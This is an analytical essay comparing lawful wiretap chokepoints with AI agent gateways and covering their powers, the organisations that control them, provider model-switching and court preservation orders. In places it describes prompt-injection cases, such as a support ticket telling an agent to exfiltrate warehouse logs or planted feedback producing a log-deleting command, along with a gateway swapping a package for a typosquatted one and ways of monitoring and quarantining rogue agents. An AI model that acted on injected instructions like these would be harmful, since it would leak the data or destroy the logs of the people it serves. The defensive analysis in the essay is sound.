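# Risks of building interception chokepoints into AI agent infrastructure

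## How lawful wiretaps and AI agents work

An interception chokepoint is a point in a communications system where much of the traffic must pass and where whoever controls it can read or change that traffic. Telephone networks have had such points for decades. Carriers build lawful intercept into their switches, a capability that lets authorised agencies obtain a target's communications or call records. A newer kind of chokepoint has developed around AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or calling other software. Many agents reach their models and tools through a gateway, a service that forwards the traffic and may inspect or change it. Organisations run gateways for ordinary reasons such as billing and key management, but a gateway also lets its operator see what the agent sends and receives.

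Outsiders have broken into lawful-intercept systems in Greece in 2004 and 2005 and, according to press reports relayed by the digital rights group EFF (2024), in the United States in 2024. Whether these break-ins are relevant to AI gateways depends partly on how similarly the two kinds of system work.

### From court order to copied call

Under the U.S. Code's *Procedure for interception of wire, oral, or electronic communications*, an investigator who wants to listen to someone's calls must apply to a judge in writing and under oath. The judge may grant the order only if there is probable cause to believe that a person is committing, has committed or is about to commit a listed offence, and that the tap will pick up communications about it. The judge must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed, look unlikely to succeed or would be too dangerous. The order names the target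 (if known), the telephone or other facility, the type of communication and the agency. It lasts at most thirty days, though a judge can extend it by up to thirty days at a time, and the agents must minimise their interception of anything outside its scope. In an emergency, specially designated officers can start listening without an order, but they must apply for one within 48 hours.

These orders are fairly rare. The U.S. Courts' *2025 Wiretap Report* (2026) counts 1,735 wiretaps authorised by federal and state judges in 2025, down from 2,297 the year before. The 2025 wiretaps cost an average of $92,963. The count excludes foreign-intelligence surveillance and most requests for only call records.

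The order obliges the carrier to help, and the next step happens on the carrier's premises. *Cisco Architecture for Lawful Intercept in IP Networks* (Baker, Foster and Sharp, 2004) describes a typical arrangement for internet-based networks. Authorised staff at the carrier enter the target, duration and type of intercept into an administration system, a step called provisioning. They often have to translate the identity that the agency supplied into one that the network can recognise. A machine called a mediation device then sends instructions to the access points, which are the switches or routers that will copy the traffic. The agency submits the request and receives the intercepted material, but never touches the carrier's internal controls.

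Setting up a lawful wiretap on an ordinary mobile network is routine. *The Athens Affair*, by Prevelakis and Spinellis, describes the procedure for the Ericsson switches that Vodafone's Greek network used. An employee fills in a dialog box. Whenever the tapped phone then makes a call, software in the switch copies the conversation into a second data stream and sends the copy to a line the police use, while the original call continues as normal.

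Baker and colleagues try to keep the target from noticing the tap. They assume the target can inspect network addresses, trace the path of data and notice a drop in quality, so the copying takes place on a device that the traffic would have crossed anyway, usually the router at the edge of the carrier's network. They also recommend that each intercept have a timeout. If the mediation device fails and stops renewing the instruction, the tap ends, so a fault cannot leave it running after its legal authorization expires.

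A wiretap can give an agency two kinds of information. Call content is what the parties say or send. Call records, which American law calls call-identifying information, cover who communicated with whom and when. The law treats content as more sensitive. According to *Can They Hear Me Now?* (Sherr, Shah and colleagues, 2009), an agency that wants only the records can generally get them by asserting that they are likely to be relevant to an investigation, without showing probable cause as it must for a content tap. When the paper was written, most law enforcement taps in the United States collected only records.

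The equipment also keeps call records and content apart. In the American industry standard that Sherr and colleagues analysed, the access points feed a delivery function inside the carrier, which passes the material to a collection function at the agency. One channel carries the call records for every target the agency has on that switch. Where the order allows it, separate channels carry content, each with one audio or data stream at a time. A Federal Communications Commission rule, reproduced by FindLaw, requires a message about a call to reach the agency within eight seconds at least 95% of the time.

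This copy can fail without the call failing, because the call does not depend on the wiretap. Sherr and colleagues found a weakness that let a target flood the narrow channel for call records with spurious signals, for example by repeatedly taking a phone off the hook, until the agency lost both call records and content. The target's own phone service was barely affected.

The U.S. Code requires the agency to record in a way that protects the recordings from editing. When the order expires, the agency must make the recordings available to the judge, who has them sealed. The judge must normally have notice served on the people named in the order within ninety days of its end, but can postpone this for good cause.

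### What CALEA made carriers build

American police once did much of their wiretapping on the telephone line itself. They attached a small device called a loop extender to the line between the target's home and the telephone exchange, which copied the audio onto a second line. Digital switching and mobile phones made this harder, so the U.S. Congress passed the *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (CALEA) in 1994, which requires carriers to have interception capability in place before any particular order arrives.

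The act lists four things that a carrier's equipment must be able to do, given a court order or other lawful authorisation:

- isolate one subscriber's communications, to the exclusion of everyone else's, and let the government intercept them;
- isolate the call-identifying information that is reasonably available to the carrier, in a form that the agency can match to the communication it belongs to;
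- deliver both in a format that the government can carry to a location away from the carrier's premises;
- do all this unobtrusively, with a minimum of interference to the subscriber's service, while protecting communications that no order covers and the secrecy of the surveillance itself.

CALEA does not let a law enforcement agency dictate a specific design, and it exempts "information services", a category that includes storing, processing and retrieving information over a network. A carrier need not decrypt what a customer has encrypted unless the carrier supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. Under section 105, interception on the carrier's switching premises may begin only with lawful authorisation and "the affirmative intervention" of one of the carrier's officers or employees.

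In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, extended the act to broadband providers that run their own facilities and to internet telephone services that connect with the ordinary telephone network. Carriers can build the interception capability themselves, buy it from a vendor or hire an outside firm to carry out intercepts, but the FCC holds the carrier responsible in every case.

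The amount of security the act requires around the capability is disputed. In January 2025 the FCC interpreted section 105 as requiring carriers to secure their networks against unlawful interception by anyone. That November it rescinded the ruling as unlawful in *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), reasoning that the statute concerns lawful wiretaps within a certain portion of a carrier's network and does not prescribe how to manage the rest. Federal law still requires the interception capability and restricts who may switch it on, but the FCC no longer interprets CALEA as imposing a general duty to defend the network around it.

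The exemption for encryption has become important in practice because carriers now often transport data they cannot read. According to U.S. Courts figures, American officials reported encryption in 525 state and federal wiretaps in 2025 and could not decipher the messages in 486 of them, about 93%. An AI gateway is in a very different position because of how an agent communicates with its model.

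### One request from a coding agent

A language model only produces text, so other software has to open files or install programs for it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a contract in which the application specifies which operations are available, the model determines when to request one, and software outside the model runs it. For most coding work, that software is the client, the agent program on the developer's machine that sends requests to the model and acts on the responses.

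This comparison uses a small example from *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) throughout. A developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing build, meaning that the program no longer compiles or passes its checks. The exchange then goes roughly as follows.

1. The client sends the model provider (the company that runs the model) the developer's prompt, together with definitions of the tools on offer. Each definition has a name, a description and a schema that sets out what inputs the tool accepts. One of the tools here runs shell commands.
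2. The model responds with a tool call, a structured instruction for the client to execute. In the format set out in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, it has an identifier, the name of the tool and the input. In this case the input is the command `npm install lodash`, which downloads and installs a common JavaScript library.
3. The client runs the command on the developer's machine.
4. The client sends back the result, which might be a success message or an error, labelled with the same identifier so that the model can match the two.

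The model may then call another tool, perhaps to run the build again, and the loop repeats until it makes no more calls. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the provider's servers instead. Tools that run on the client carry more risk because a coding agent's shell command runs with the same authority as the developer, as Xie and colleagues point out. It can usually read or delete whatever the developer can.

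### Where the encryption ends

All of this is normally encrypted when it crosses the internet. The client and server set up an encrypted session using Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web banking. The server proves its identity with a certificate, the two sides agree on secret keys, and the networks between them then carry ciphertext. Someone tapping the line can still see which addresses are communicating, when, and how much data they exchange, but can't read the prompt or the command.

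TLS protects data only between the two ends of a session, and a gateway is one of those ends. The developer configures the client with the gateway's address instead of the provider's, often by changing a single setting. The client then opens a TLS session with the gateway, which decrypts the request. In the design that Xie and colleagues describe, the gateway checks the caller's credential, picks one of the provider accounts it manages, attaches that account's key and opens a second TLS session to the provider. The response returns through the same two sessions. Both sessions are properly encrypted and both certificates are genuine, so nothing triggers a warning. Inside the gateway, the whole exchange is in plain text, including the prompt, the tool definitions, the tool call, the result and any passwords or keys they contain.

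Engineers call this terminating the session, and it does not require anyone to break encryption or pick out a target. A telephone switch makes an extra copy only for the numbers that staff have provisioned, whereas a gateway of this type decrypts every request from every client to forward it. Policy and software settings determine what the operator does with the plain text afterwards.

### Five powers over the same request

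A gateway in that position has five powers. The table shows how each one applies to the developer's failing build and compares it with what a lawful telephone intercept does.

| Power | What the gateway does | On the request to fix the build | Lawful telephone intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Inspects traffic as it passes | Sees the prompt, the install command and any key in the traffic | Yes, within the order |
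| Record | Keeps a copy | Stores the prompt, the command and its output | Yes, within the order |
| Block | Stops a message from going further | Refuses the prompt, or withholds the install command so that nothing runs | No |
| Alter | Changes a message and passes it on | Swaps `lodash` for a package with a nearly identical name | No |
| Reroute | Sends the request to a different model, provider or destination from the one the client asked for | Passes the prompt to another company's model | No |

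The last column describes only the intercept function, not everything a telephone company could do. A carrier's switch sets up calls, so the carrier could refuse a call or connect it to the wrong number. CALEA doesn't give agencies that power. It entitles them to a copy, and the requirement of minimum interference suggests that they can't go further.

All five powers have legitimate uses. An operator might block a command that would wipe a disk, remove a customer's password from a prompt before it leaves the company, or send requests to a second provider when the first is down. Harmful uses rely on the same mechanisms, and the client has few ways to tell the difference. Blocking is the easiest to notice because the request fails or the expected answer never comes. Rerouting may leave no trace. Baker and colleagues avoided rerouting in their wiretap because a careful target might detect the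 change of path, but a gateway's client already lets the gateway choose the path and sees only the gateway's address. According to Xie and colleagues, an agent cannot tell from the outside whether it has received the provider's exact response or a substitute.

Altering messages departs furthest from telephone wiretapping. Suppose the gateway changes `lodash` in the install command to the name of a hostile package that differs by one letter. The altered tool call still fits the schema, and the client never sees the original, so it installs the package, whose code can then run on the developer's machine. Some clients ask the user to approve each command first, but they display the altered command, so the user has to read closely to catch the change. The gateway can also change the result that the client sends back. The model might then receive a report that the build passed when it failed,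 or that an existing file is missing, and base its next tool call on that.

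## What AI gateways do, and why organisations want them

AI gateways are now ordinary business software. In November 2026 Microsoft made its Azure AI Gateway generally available as a standalone service, with 10,000 free requests a month for each gateway, according to InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent Router* describes an open-source alternative that handles failover, credentials and usage limits for both models and tools. The word "gateway" covers four kinds of service, which differ in who runs them and what passes through them.

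| Kind of gateway | Who runs it | What it sees in plain text | Powers in normal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisation's own | The company or university whose people use the agents | Prompts, tool definitions, tool calls, results and responses, tied to a named person or application | All five |
| Third-party router | An outside firm that resells or brokers access to models | The same traffic, from many unrelated customers | Mainly read, record and reroute, though the operator could use all five |
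| Tool gateway | Usually the organisation | Lists of tools, calls to the tools behind it and their results, but usually not the rest of the conversation | Read, record, block and alter |
| Provider's routing layer | The model provider | Every request that reaches the provider | Read, block and reroute |

### Four places to put a gateway

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that the payments company PayPal runs for its own staff and applications. In September 2026 the gateway served more than 12,000 developers and carried about 200 billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process) a day to and from more than 100 models. It has to read each request because the message contains the name of the model the client wants. It records the caller, the model and the cost. It blocks requests that exceed a spending limit.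 It also blocks requests for models the caller may not use, returning the same "not found" reply as for a model that doesn't exist. If an endpoint fails, the gateway can try another.

The gateway also alters messages, mostly to translate between different providers' formats. For some uses, it replaces personal or payment data in a prompt with realistic stand-ins, then restores the original values in the model's response. This protects customers' data, but the same ability to alter messages could be used to swap a legitimate package such as `lodash` for a hostile one.

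The same powers are useful to universities. *Policy-Governed LLM Routing with Intent Matching for Instrument Laboratories* (2026) describes a teaching laboratory's gateway that lets instructors add text to students' prompts. The gateway logs the student's ID, the model and the cost at every turn. Questions it sends to models on the university's own machines never leave the campus network.

A third-party router is in much the same technical position, but the customer does not control it. Customers use routers to avoid connecting separately to each provider, but this usually lets an outside firm see everything their agents send and receive. A dishonest or badly configured router could hide a fallback or invent usage figures, according to *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026). Researchers have found some routers inserting malicious code.

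Tool gateways sit between the client and its tools. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data. A program that offers a set of tools is called an MCP server, and the gateway gives the agent one address for many servers. Less of the agent's activity passes through a tool gateway than through a model gateway. In the example of the failing build, the client runs `npm install lodash` directly on the developer's machine, so the command would not pass through a tool gateway unless the organisation had put the shell tool behind it.

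A tool gateway can influence an agent before the agent calls any tool, because it controls which tools the agent finds. *GatewayBench* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven gateways on 524 tasks, with up to 1,500 irrelevant tools added. Some gateways show the agent every tool at once, while others show only a few search functions that the agent uses to find the tools it needs. With GPT-5.4, the stronger of the two models tested, both designs did about equally well on ordinary tasks, but the gateways with search functions were substantially more resistant to indirect attacks. Almost all of that difference came from attacks planted in the tools themselves. The security benefit of a tool gateway therefore depends on its design.

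The provider's routing layer controls which model answers a request, or whether any model does. OpenAI, for instance, may temporarily revoke a customer's access to certain models if it detects enough suspicious cybersecurity activity, and requests to those models then return an error. The routing layer gives nobody new access to the text, since the provider has to process a request to answer it.

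### Rerouting for cost, failover and safety

Rerouting for cost means choosing a model for each request by weighing price against quality. An easy question might go to a small model and a hard one to an expensive model. The teaching laboratory's gateway compares a student's question with a library of known questions, checks the budget and the instructor's policy, and picks a model. It tries to keep follow-up questions on the same model so that the conversation stays coherent. It also logs the reasons for each choice, which is unusual. According to *SEAR* (2026), most routers optimise an overall score and do not show how much each factor contributed to a choice. This lack of explanation matters more when an outside firm runs the router, because the firm could charge for an expensive model, secretly use a cheap one and keep the difference.

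Gateways use failover to respond to outages. PayPal's gateway retries a request once, at another endpoint, and only if the connection fails or the service reports that it is unavailable. It returns all other errors to the client so that a wave of retries does not worsen a provider's problems. A gateway can do this using error codes alone, without examining the prompt.

Safety rerouting depends on the content of the request. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Fable models and sends many of the flagged ones, such as requests to build malware, to its less capable Opus models. It blocks some requests outright, including attempts to extract the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement, in which automated monitors sent high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker cyber capabilities.

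Developers who use Anthropic's models through its programming interface have more control over what happens when a request is blocked. The response is marked as a refusal and includes the policy area, and the developer can decide whether to try another model. Developers can also ask Anthropic to retry automatically, in which case the response includes a note that the model was switched. Providers have not always been this open. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic made some hidden safeguards on Fable 5 visible only after researchers complained.

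The client can usually confirm an outage with other people, but has to take the operator's word that a prompt was easy or dangerous, because that judgement happens inside the operator's software.

### The case for a single point of control

Suppose a customer files a ticket with a company's customer support agent, an AI system. The ticket says that, to help debug a problem, the agent should collect all the logs it can reach in the company's data warehouses, compress them and upload them to an outside address. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) uses this example to explain prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the agent reads. The agent may treat the instructions as part of its job, and every step it then takes uses access that the company gave it.

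The company could train or instruct the agent to refuse, but Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, think this shouldn't be the main defence. A language model's behaviour varies from run to run, and an attack that corrupts the agent's task can also corrupt its judgement about whether to refuse, so the agent can't reliably block its own leaks. They want the check to sit outside the agent, with rules the agent can't edit. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, compare such external systems to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in ways that driver training can't.

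Credential management is perhaps the most easily accepted reason to use a gateway. Many organisations give all their staff the same key to a service. Errico and colleagues point out that replacing such a key means updating everyone's settings, that the logs show every action under one identity, and that one compromised computer exposes the key for the whole organisation. A gateway can hold the key and give each person a separate login. PayPal's developers never receive a provider's key, so a leaked configuration file does not reveal one. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a deployment in which an employee installs one connector, signs in with their usual company account and can then use every approved tool server with no further setup.

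Permissions are harder to manage without a central point. When Errico and colleagues wrote, the official MCP server for the code-hosting site GitHub offered more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most agent software gave users no easy way to limit the agent to the safe ones. Servers could also add tools later without anyone's approval. At a gateway, administrators can list the tools each role may use, review new tools before agents get them, and hold a server at a version they have already checked. In September 2025, an update to an unofficial server for the email service Postmark, which had about 1,500 downloads a week, made the server secretly copy every outgoing email to an attacker. A company that had held the server at its older version would not have received the update until someone reviewed it.

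Organisations need a way to stop an agent that misbehaves. MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the documentation for a commercial gateway, describes one method. A detection policy monitors an agent's traffic and flags suspicious signs, such as leaked personal data. A staff member reviews the history and can quarantine the agent, which makes the gateway refuse requests that carry the agent's identity. The audit log records who quarantined the agent and when, and staff can lift the quarantine if the alarm was false. The product never quarantines an agent without this review, so a slow review delays containment.

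Chan and colleagues consider the same idea at a larger scale. If online services gave agents and human users separate channels, a service could suspend the agent channel while a worm was spreading between agents, without interrupting human users.

Investigators also need to reconstruct what happened. Errico and colleagues want every action logged with the user, the time, the session, the original prompt, the tool, its inputs and the full result. In the support ticket case, an investigator could use these entries to trace the customer's text to the query on the data warehouse and then to the upload. Chan and colleagues add that a record of a user's explicit approval would help settle who was responsible for a harmful action.

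Making such a log complete takes work. PayPal's engineers first queued usage records in memory, but when the queue filled up or a client disconnected early, they lost some records without noticing. They moved the records to the access log of the underlying proxy software, which writes an entry even for blocked and interrupted requests. Those entries mainly cover identity, model, tokens and cost, so they suit billing better than an investigation of what an agent did. The fuller log that Errico and colleagues propose would be more useful after an incident but would also hold far more sensitive material, even with passwords and personal data redacted as they recommend.

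Some of these advocates have a commercial interest. Jiquan Ngiam, one of the MCP paper's three authors, works at MintMCP, which promotes its own gateway in *What is an Agent Gateway?* (2026). PayPal's engineers are reporting on a system they built. The argument about shared keys holds regardless of who makes it, but claims about how well gateways work need measurements, and Errico and colleagues offer none of delay. They treat "no user-perceptible latency increase" as a design objective and acknowledge that a gateway adds complexity and can become a single point of failure.

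### Aegis, a test of tool-call interception

Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, built and measured a system of this kind. Aegis catches a tool call after the model has produced it and before anything runs. Code inside the client pauses the call and sends it to a gateway, which checks it in three stages:

1. It extracts all the text from the call's inputs, including text buried up to 32 levels deep in nested data.
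2. It compares that text with 22 patterns associated with known attacks or leaks, such as tampering with database queries or reading password files.
3. It applies the organisation's own rules.

The gateway then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person, who has up to five minutes to respond while the agent waits. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback. An instruction planted in the feedback leads the model to produce a database command that would read the user table and delete the audit log. An ordinary monitoring tool could record the deletion only after the agent had attempted it, whereas Aegis is meant to stop the command before it runs.

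Yuan and colleagues ran 48 attacks against the system, and it blocked them all. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false-positive rate of 1.2%. In a test of 1,000 calls on a local deployment, the system added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than about 23 milliseconds for 99% of calls.

The delay figure is the most convincing of these results. A model typically takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so a few extra milliseconds hardly matter, and slowness is not a good reason to reject gateways. A gateway elsewhere on the network would probably still be fast enough. PayPal measured a median overhead of 4 milliseconds on a different design, although its benchmark left out response processing.

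The perfect score on attacks is much weaker evidence. Yuan and colleagues drew the 48 attacks from documented techniques, and most fall into categories that the 22 patterns cover. Even if the attacks had been a random sample of everything the system would face, catching all 48 would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. Only two of the attacks involved sending data out of the organisation. A filter that missed three quarters of such attacks would still have a one in sixteen chance of catching both.

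Real attackers can also adapt, especially as the code is public, and the paper acknowledges that new variants may get through. In the `lodash` example, a command to install a hostile package whose name differs from `lodash` by one letter matches none of the published shell patterns, so it would probably pass the scan. The organisation's own rules could catch it, but only if someone had written a list of permitted packages.

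The false-positive rate is low for a single call, but agents make many calls. At 1.2%, an agent that made 50 calls on a task would have about a 45% chance of at least one wrongful stop if the errors were spread evenly. In practice they would cluster, because all six false positives came from legitimate database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. An agent that works with databases would run into the problem often, while one that edits documents might never see it. Administrators can add exceptions for particular tools. The test shows that a gateway can intercept tool calls with little overhead and stop well-known attacks, but it didn't measure how well the gateway would protect against someone trying to get past it.

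### Traffic that goes around the gateway

A gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it. A developer might use a personal account with a model provider, or an agent might write a program that contacts a service directly. Aegis does not cover calls made outside the client software it has modified. MuleSoft's kill switch works only on the connections where an administrator has applied it, so a quarantined agent may still be able to use others. Chan and colleagues see the same weakness in their agent channels, which would miss many incidents if few agents used them.

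Advocates reply that organisations should close the other routes. Tran and colleagues take this idea from Ethane, an earlier design for company networks whose central principle was that network policies work only if all traffic passes through the point of enforcement. They would deny agents all outside contact by default. For each task, the organisation would grant an agent a narrow, revocable permission that names the destination, the kind of data and the purpose. Errico and colleagues would also stop staff from running unapproved tool servers on their own machines. Central credentials also help, because an agent that has never held the company's key cannot use the company's account to call a provider directly.

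Closing the other routes is a good solution for a company that controls its own network and computers, but much less useful for a freelancer with a laptop. Tran and colleagues accept that their design can't control what outside services do with data once it leaves the organisation. Closing the other routes also makes the gateway a more complete interception chokepoint. Sasidharan and colleagues acknowledge that PayPal's gateway is "a high-value target" because it handles credentials for every provider.

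### Traffic without the user's intent

The other objection is that a gateway can check what an agent does, but not whether the user wanted it. A command to delete a folder looks the same whether the developer asked for a tidy-up or an attacker planted the instruction. Tran and colleagues recognise that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but can't stop it from sharing too much with an approved one. Medical details might be appropriate for a health application but not for a restaurant booking, even if the agent is allowed to contact both services. This distinction is especially hard for a tool gateway to make because it usually has no access to the conversation that led to the call.

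Tran and colleagues propose giving the gateway more context. Fixed rules would handle the clear cases, and the rest would go to a second checker. This checker would consider the user's intent, the current task, the sensitivity of the data and the agent's recent actions, then allow the action, change it, refuse it or ask a person. The design seems sensible, but the paper does not test it. Tran and colleagues admit that an attacker could get a harmful action approved by manipulating the context that the agent supplies. Their design also allows language models to make these judgements, which would bring back some of the unpredictability they wanted to avoid.

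Chan and colleagues warn that asking a person may not work well, because people ignore alerts that come too often or are hard to understand, and tend to trust automated systems without checking them. AI monitors could do some of this work, though the more capable ones cost more to run.

Giving a gateway more context also increases surveillance of users. A gateway can check destinations while seeing very little of what users write. To judge whether an action fits its purpose, it needs the prompt, the task history and probably the user's identity, and whoever controls the gateway can then access all of this.

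## Who can command a gateway

Control over a gateway has three parts, which different parties often hold. Custody means running the machine that handles the plain text. Authority means the power to give the operator an order it must follow, whether as its employer, its customer or a court. Visibility means learning that someone gave the order. In an American wiretap, the carrier has custody and the judge has authority, while the target normally has no visibility until after the tap ends.

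A company that runs its own gateway has custody and most of the authority, and a legal demand for the records would normally go to its lawyers. If it pays a vendor to host the gateway, it can still set the rules through a control panel, but the vendor's engineers run the machine, and a court can order the vendor to act without asking the customer. A company that installs a vendor's software on its own servers has custody, but the vendor still writes the updates.

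The model provider has custody of everything that reaches its routing layer and sets the rules for refusing or redirecting requests. The cloud host, which rents out the computers that a gateway runs on, normally doesn't control the gateway's rules, but its administrators could copy data from a machine's memory unless special hardware prevented it. The state seldom has custody of these machines, but it has authority over the companies that do, and it can sometimes forbid them to disclose its orders.

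### One request through four companies

Suppose the developer with the failing build works for a British company. The company's coding agents reach their models through a gateway that a vendor hosts on an American cloud service, and the model provider is American too.

| Step | Who can read the plain text | Who can reroute | Whom a court or state can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client sends the request from the developer's laptop | The employer, if it manages the laptop | The employer, by changing the gateway's address | The employer |
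| An internet carrier takes the request to the gateway | Nobody; the carrier sees only addresses, times and volumes | The carrier could misdirect the connection, but the client should reject a server without the right certificate | The carrier |
| The gateway decrypts the request and forwards it | The vendor, and the employer if the service gives it logs | The vendor, and the employer through its settings | The vendor |
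| The cloud host's computers run the gateway throughout | The host, in principle | The host, if it took over the machine | The host |
| The provider's model produces a response | The provider's automated systems, and its staff if it keeps the text | The provider, among its own models | The provider |
| The response returns through the gateway | The vendor, and the employer | The vendor could substitute another model's response or alter the tool call | The vendor |

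An investigator who wants the developer's prompts can therefore approach the employer, the vendor, the host or the provider. The employer can contest a demand it receives, but it may not learn of one sent to another company. Under the Stored Communications Act, the main American law on access to stored messages and files, a court can forbid a provider from telling its customer about a warrant if, for example, the news might lead someone to destroy evidence. The company that receives a demand also has to check whether it is genuine, because criminals have forged such requests.

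The developer can see less than any of the companies. If the answers suddenly get worse, the developer can't easily tell whether the cause is the employer's budget settings, a decision by the vendor or a safety check at the provider.

### When a provider changes the model

Providers have used this power openly, half-openly and in secret. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, published on 2 September 2025, announced that the company would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, "regardless of which model a person first selected". Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and in OpenAI's tests they followed the company's safety guidelines more consistently.

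Users of the older GPT-4o model reacted strongly when the tests began. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model "when asked" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). By October, OpenAI had changed the arrangement again to send sensitive parts of conversations that began on a non-reasoning model to GPT-5 Instant, which could respond faster, according to its *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). OpenAI had made the policy public, but users had to ask to find out which model was handling a particular message.

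OpenAI's rerouting of suspected cyber misuse to GPT-5.2 was harder to notice in Codex, its coding agent. In the forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a paying customer reported that on 12 February 2026 the agent had become slower and felt different. The customer turned on detailed logging and found GPT-5.2 named in the response. The switching later returned even though the customer had verified their identity, OpenAI's official way to regain access. OpenAI had added a notice of the switch to an early test version of one client and was still adding it to the others. This is one customer's account, but the log entry matches OpenAI's published policy. The customer could check only because the response included the real model's name, which a gateway between the client and OpenAI could have rewritten.

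Anthropic went further with Fable 5 in June 2026. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the model's original documentation, which described safeguards against requests to help build frontier language models. These safeguards would "not be visible to the user". The request would stay on the same model, but Anthropic would make the answers less useful by changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity as it ran, or applying a small amount of extra training. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

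A log like the one in the Codex case would have looked normal, because the model's name would have been correct. A developer who received poor code could not have told whether the model had been deliberately weakened or had made an ordinary mistake. The passage was one paragraph in a 319-page document, but Fortune reported that criticism began within hours of the release. Anthropic reversed the policy within two days.

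Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Willison (2026) also reproduced this explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. The company called its choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". The reasoning has some merit, since an attacker who sees every refusal learns where the boundary is. But the people affected had done nothing to show they were attackers, and some of them may have worked for Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) gives the motive as concern about speeding up developers who might lack adequate safeguards. Customers had no way to check whether the company was applying the rule for that reason.

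Both companies now give more notice. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the company's own applications will show a notice at every switch and label the response. Users can turn switching off, in which case a flagged conversation pauses. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text that the user never typed can trigger a switch. In principle, someone could downgrade another person's agent by planting such text in a shared document.

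OpenAI holds a flagged GPT-5.6 request for a further automated check and shows the user a message. The user can wait or choose a faster, less capable model, and OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently. If an account sends many requests that look risky, the extra checks may temporarily apply to everything it sends to the affected models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Once the checks cover ChatGPT, activity in Codex can trigger them in ChatGPT too.

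These notices reach whatever is connected to the provider, which in the British developer's case is the gateway. The developer will find out about a switch only if the vendor passes the notice on.

### Orders to keep records

A court can also command a provider at the request of a private company. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they asked the court to stop it from deleting chat logs that might be evidence. In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to keep all its logs, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the ones that users wanted deleted. OpenAI objected that deletion was expected by users and under many privacy laws, and did not say whether it would set the logs aside without an order.

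On 13 May 2025, Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data that would otherwise be deleted" (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The order applied even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it. District Judge Sidney Stein left it in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete their chats because they were infringing copyright.

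According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT, and developers who used the company's programming interface on ordinary terms. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu, or customers with a zero data retention agreement, whose prompts and responses OpenAI never stored. If the gateway vendor held an ordinary account with OpenAI, our developer's deleted prompts would have stayed on OpenAI's servers, and the developer might not have known that OpenAI was involved.

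The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) mostly ended OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also had to keep preserving data from accounts linked to dozens of named websites, wherever the account holders were. In October the company wrote that only a small, audited legal and security team could access the stored data, and that it would not give the data to The Times or the court "at this time".

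The order was public and did not give the publishers live access to anyone's chats, but it overrode the deletion choices of a very large number of people whom nobody had individually accused. Unlike a wiretap order, a preservation order in a civil case requires neither probable cause nor a named target or facility. A court could issue a similar order against a gateway vendor that keeps logs.

The data a court can demand depends on what the company retains. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models. In August 2026 it wrote that customers would probably dislike the policy but that it was essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests (Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026). The security reason is plausible, since a series of harmless-looking questions can add up to an attack. But the policy also makes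 a month of customers' prompts available for other purposes if a court requires it.

OpenAI is trying to detect such patterns without holding readable records. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system in which the customer stores the text, or OpenAI stores it encrypted under keys that the customer holds. Automated checks compare related requests and send OpenAI only a category and a severity. The customer sees the full alert and can decide whether to share the text in an appeal. An investigator who wanted the stored prompts would have to go to the customer, who would then know about the request. One exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps for review because American law requires it to report them.

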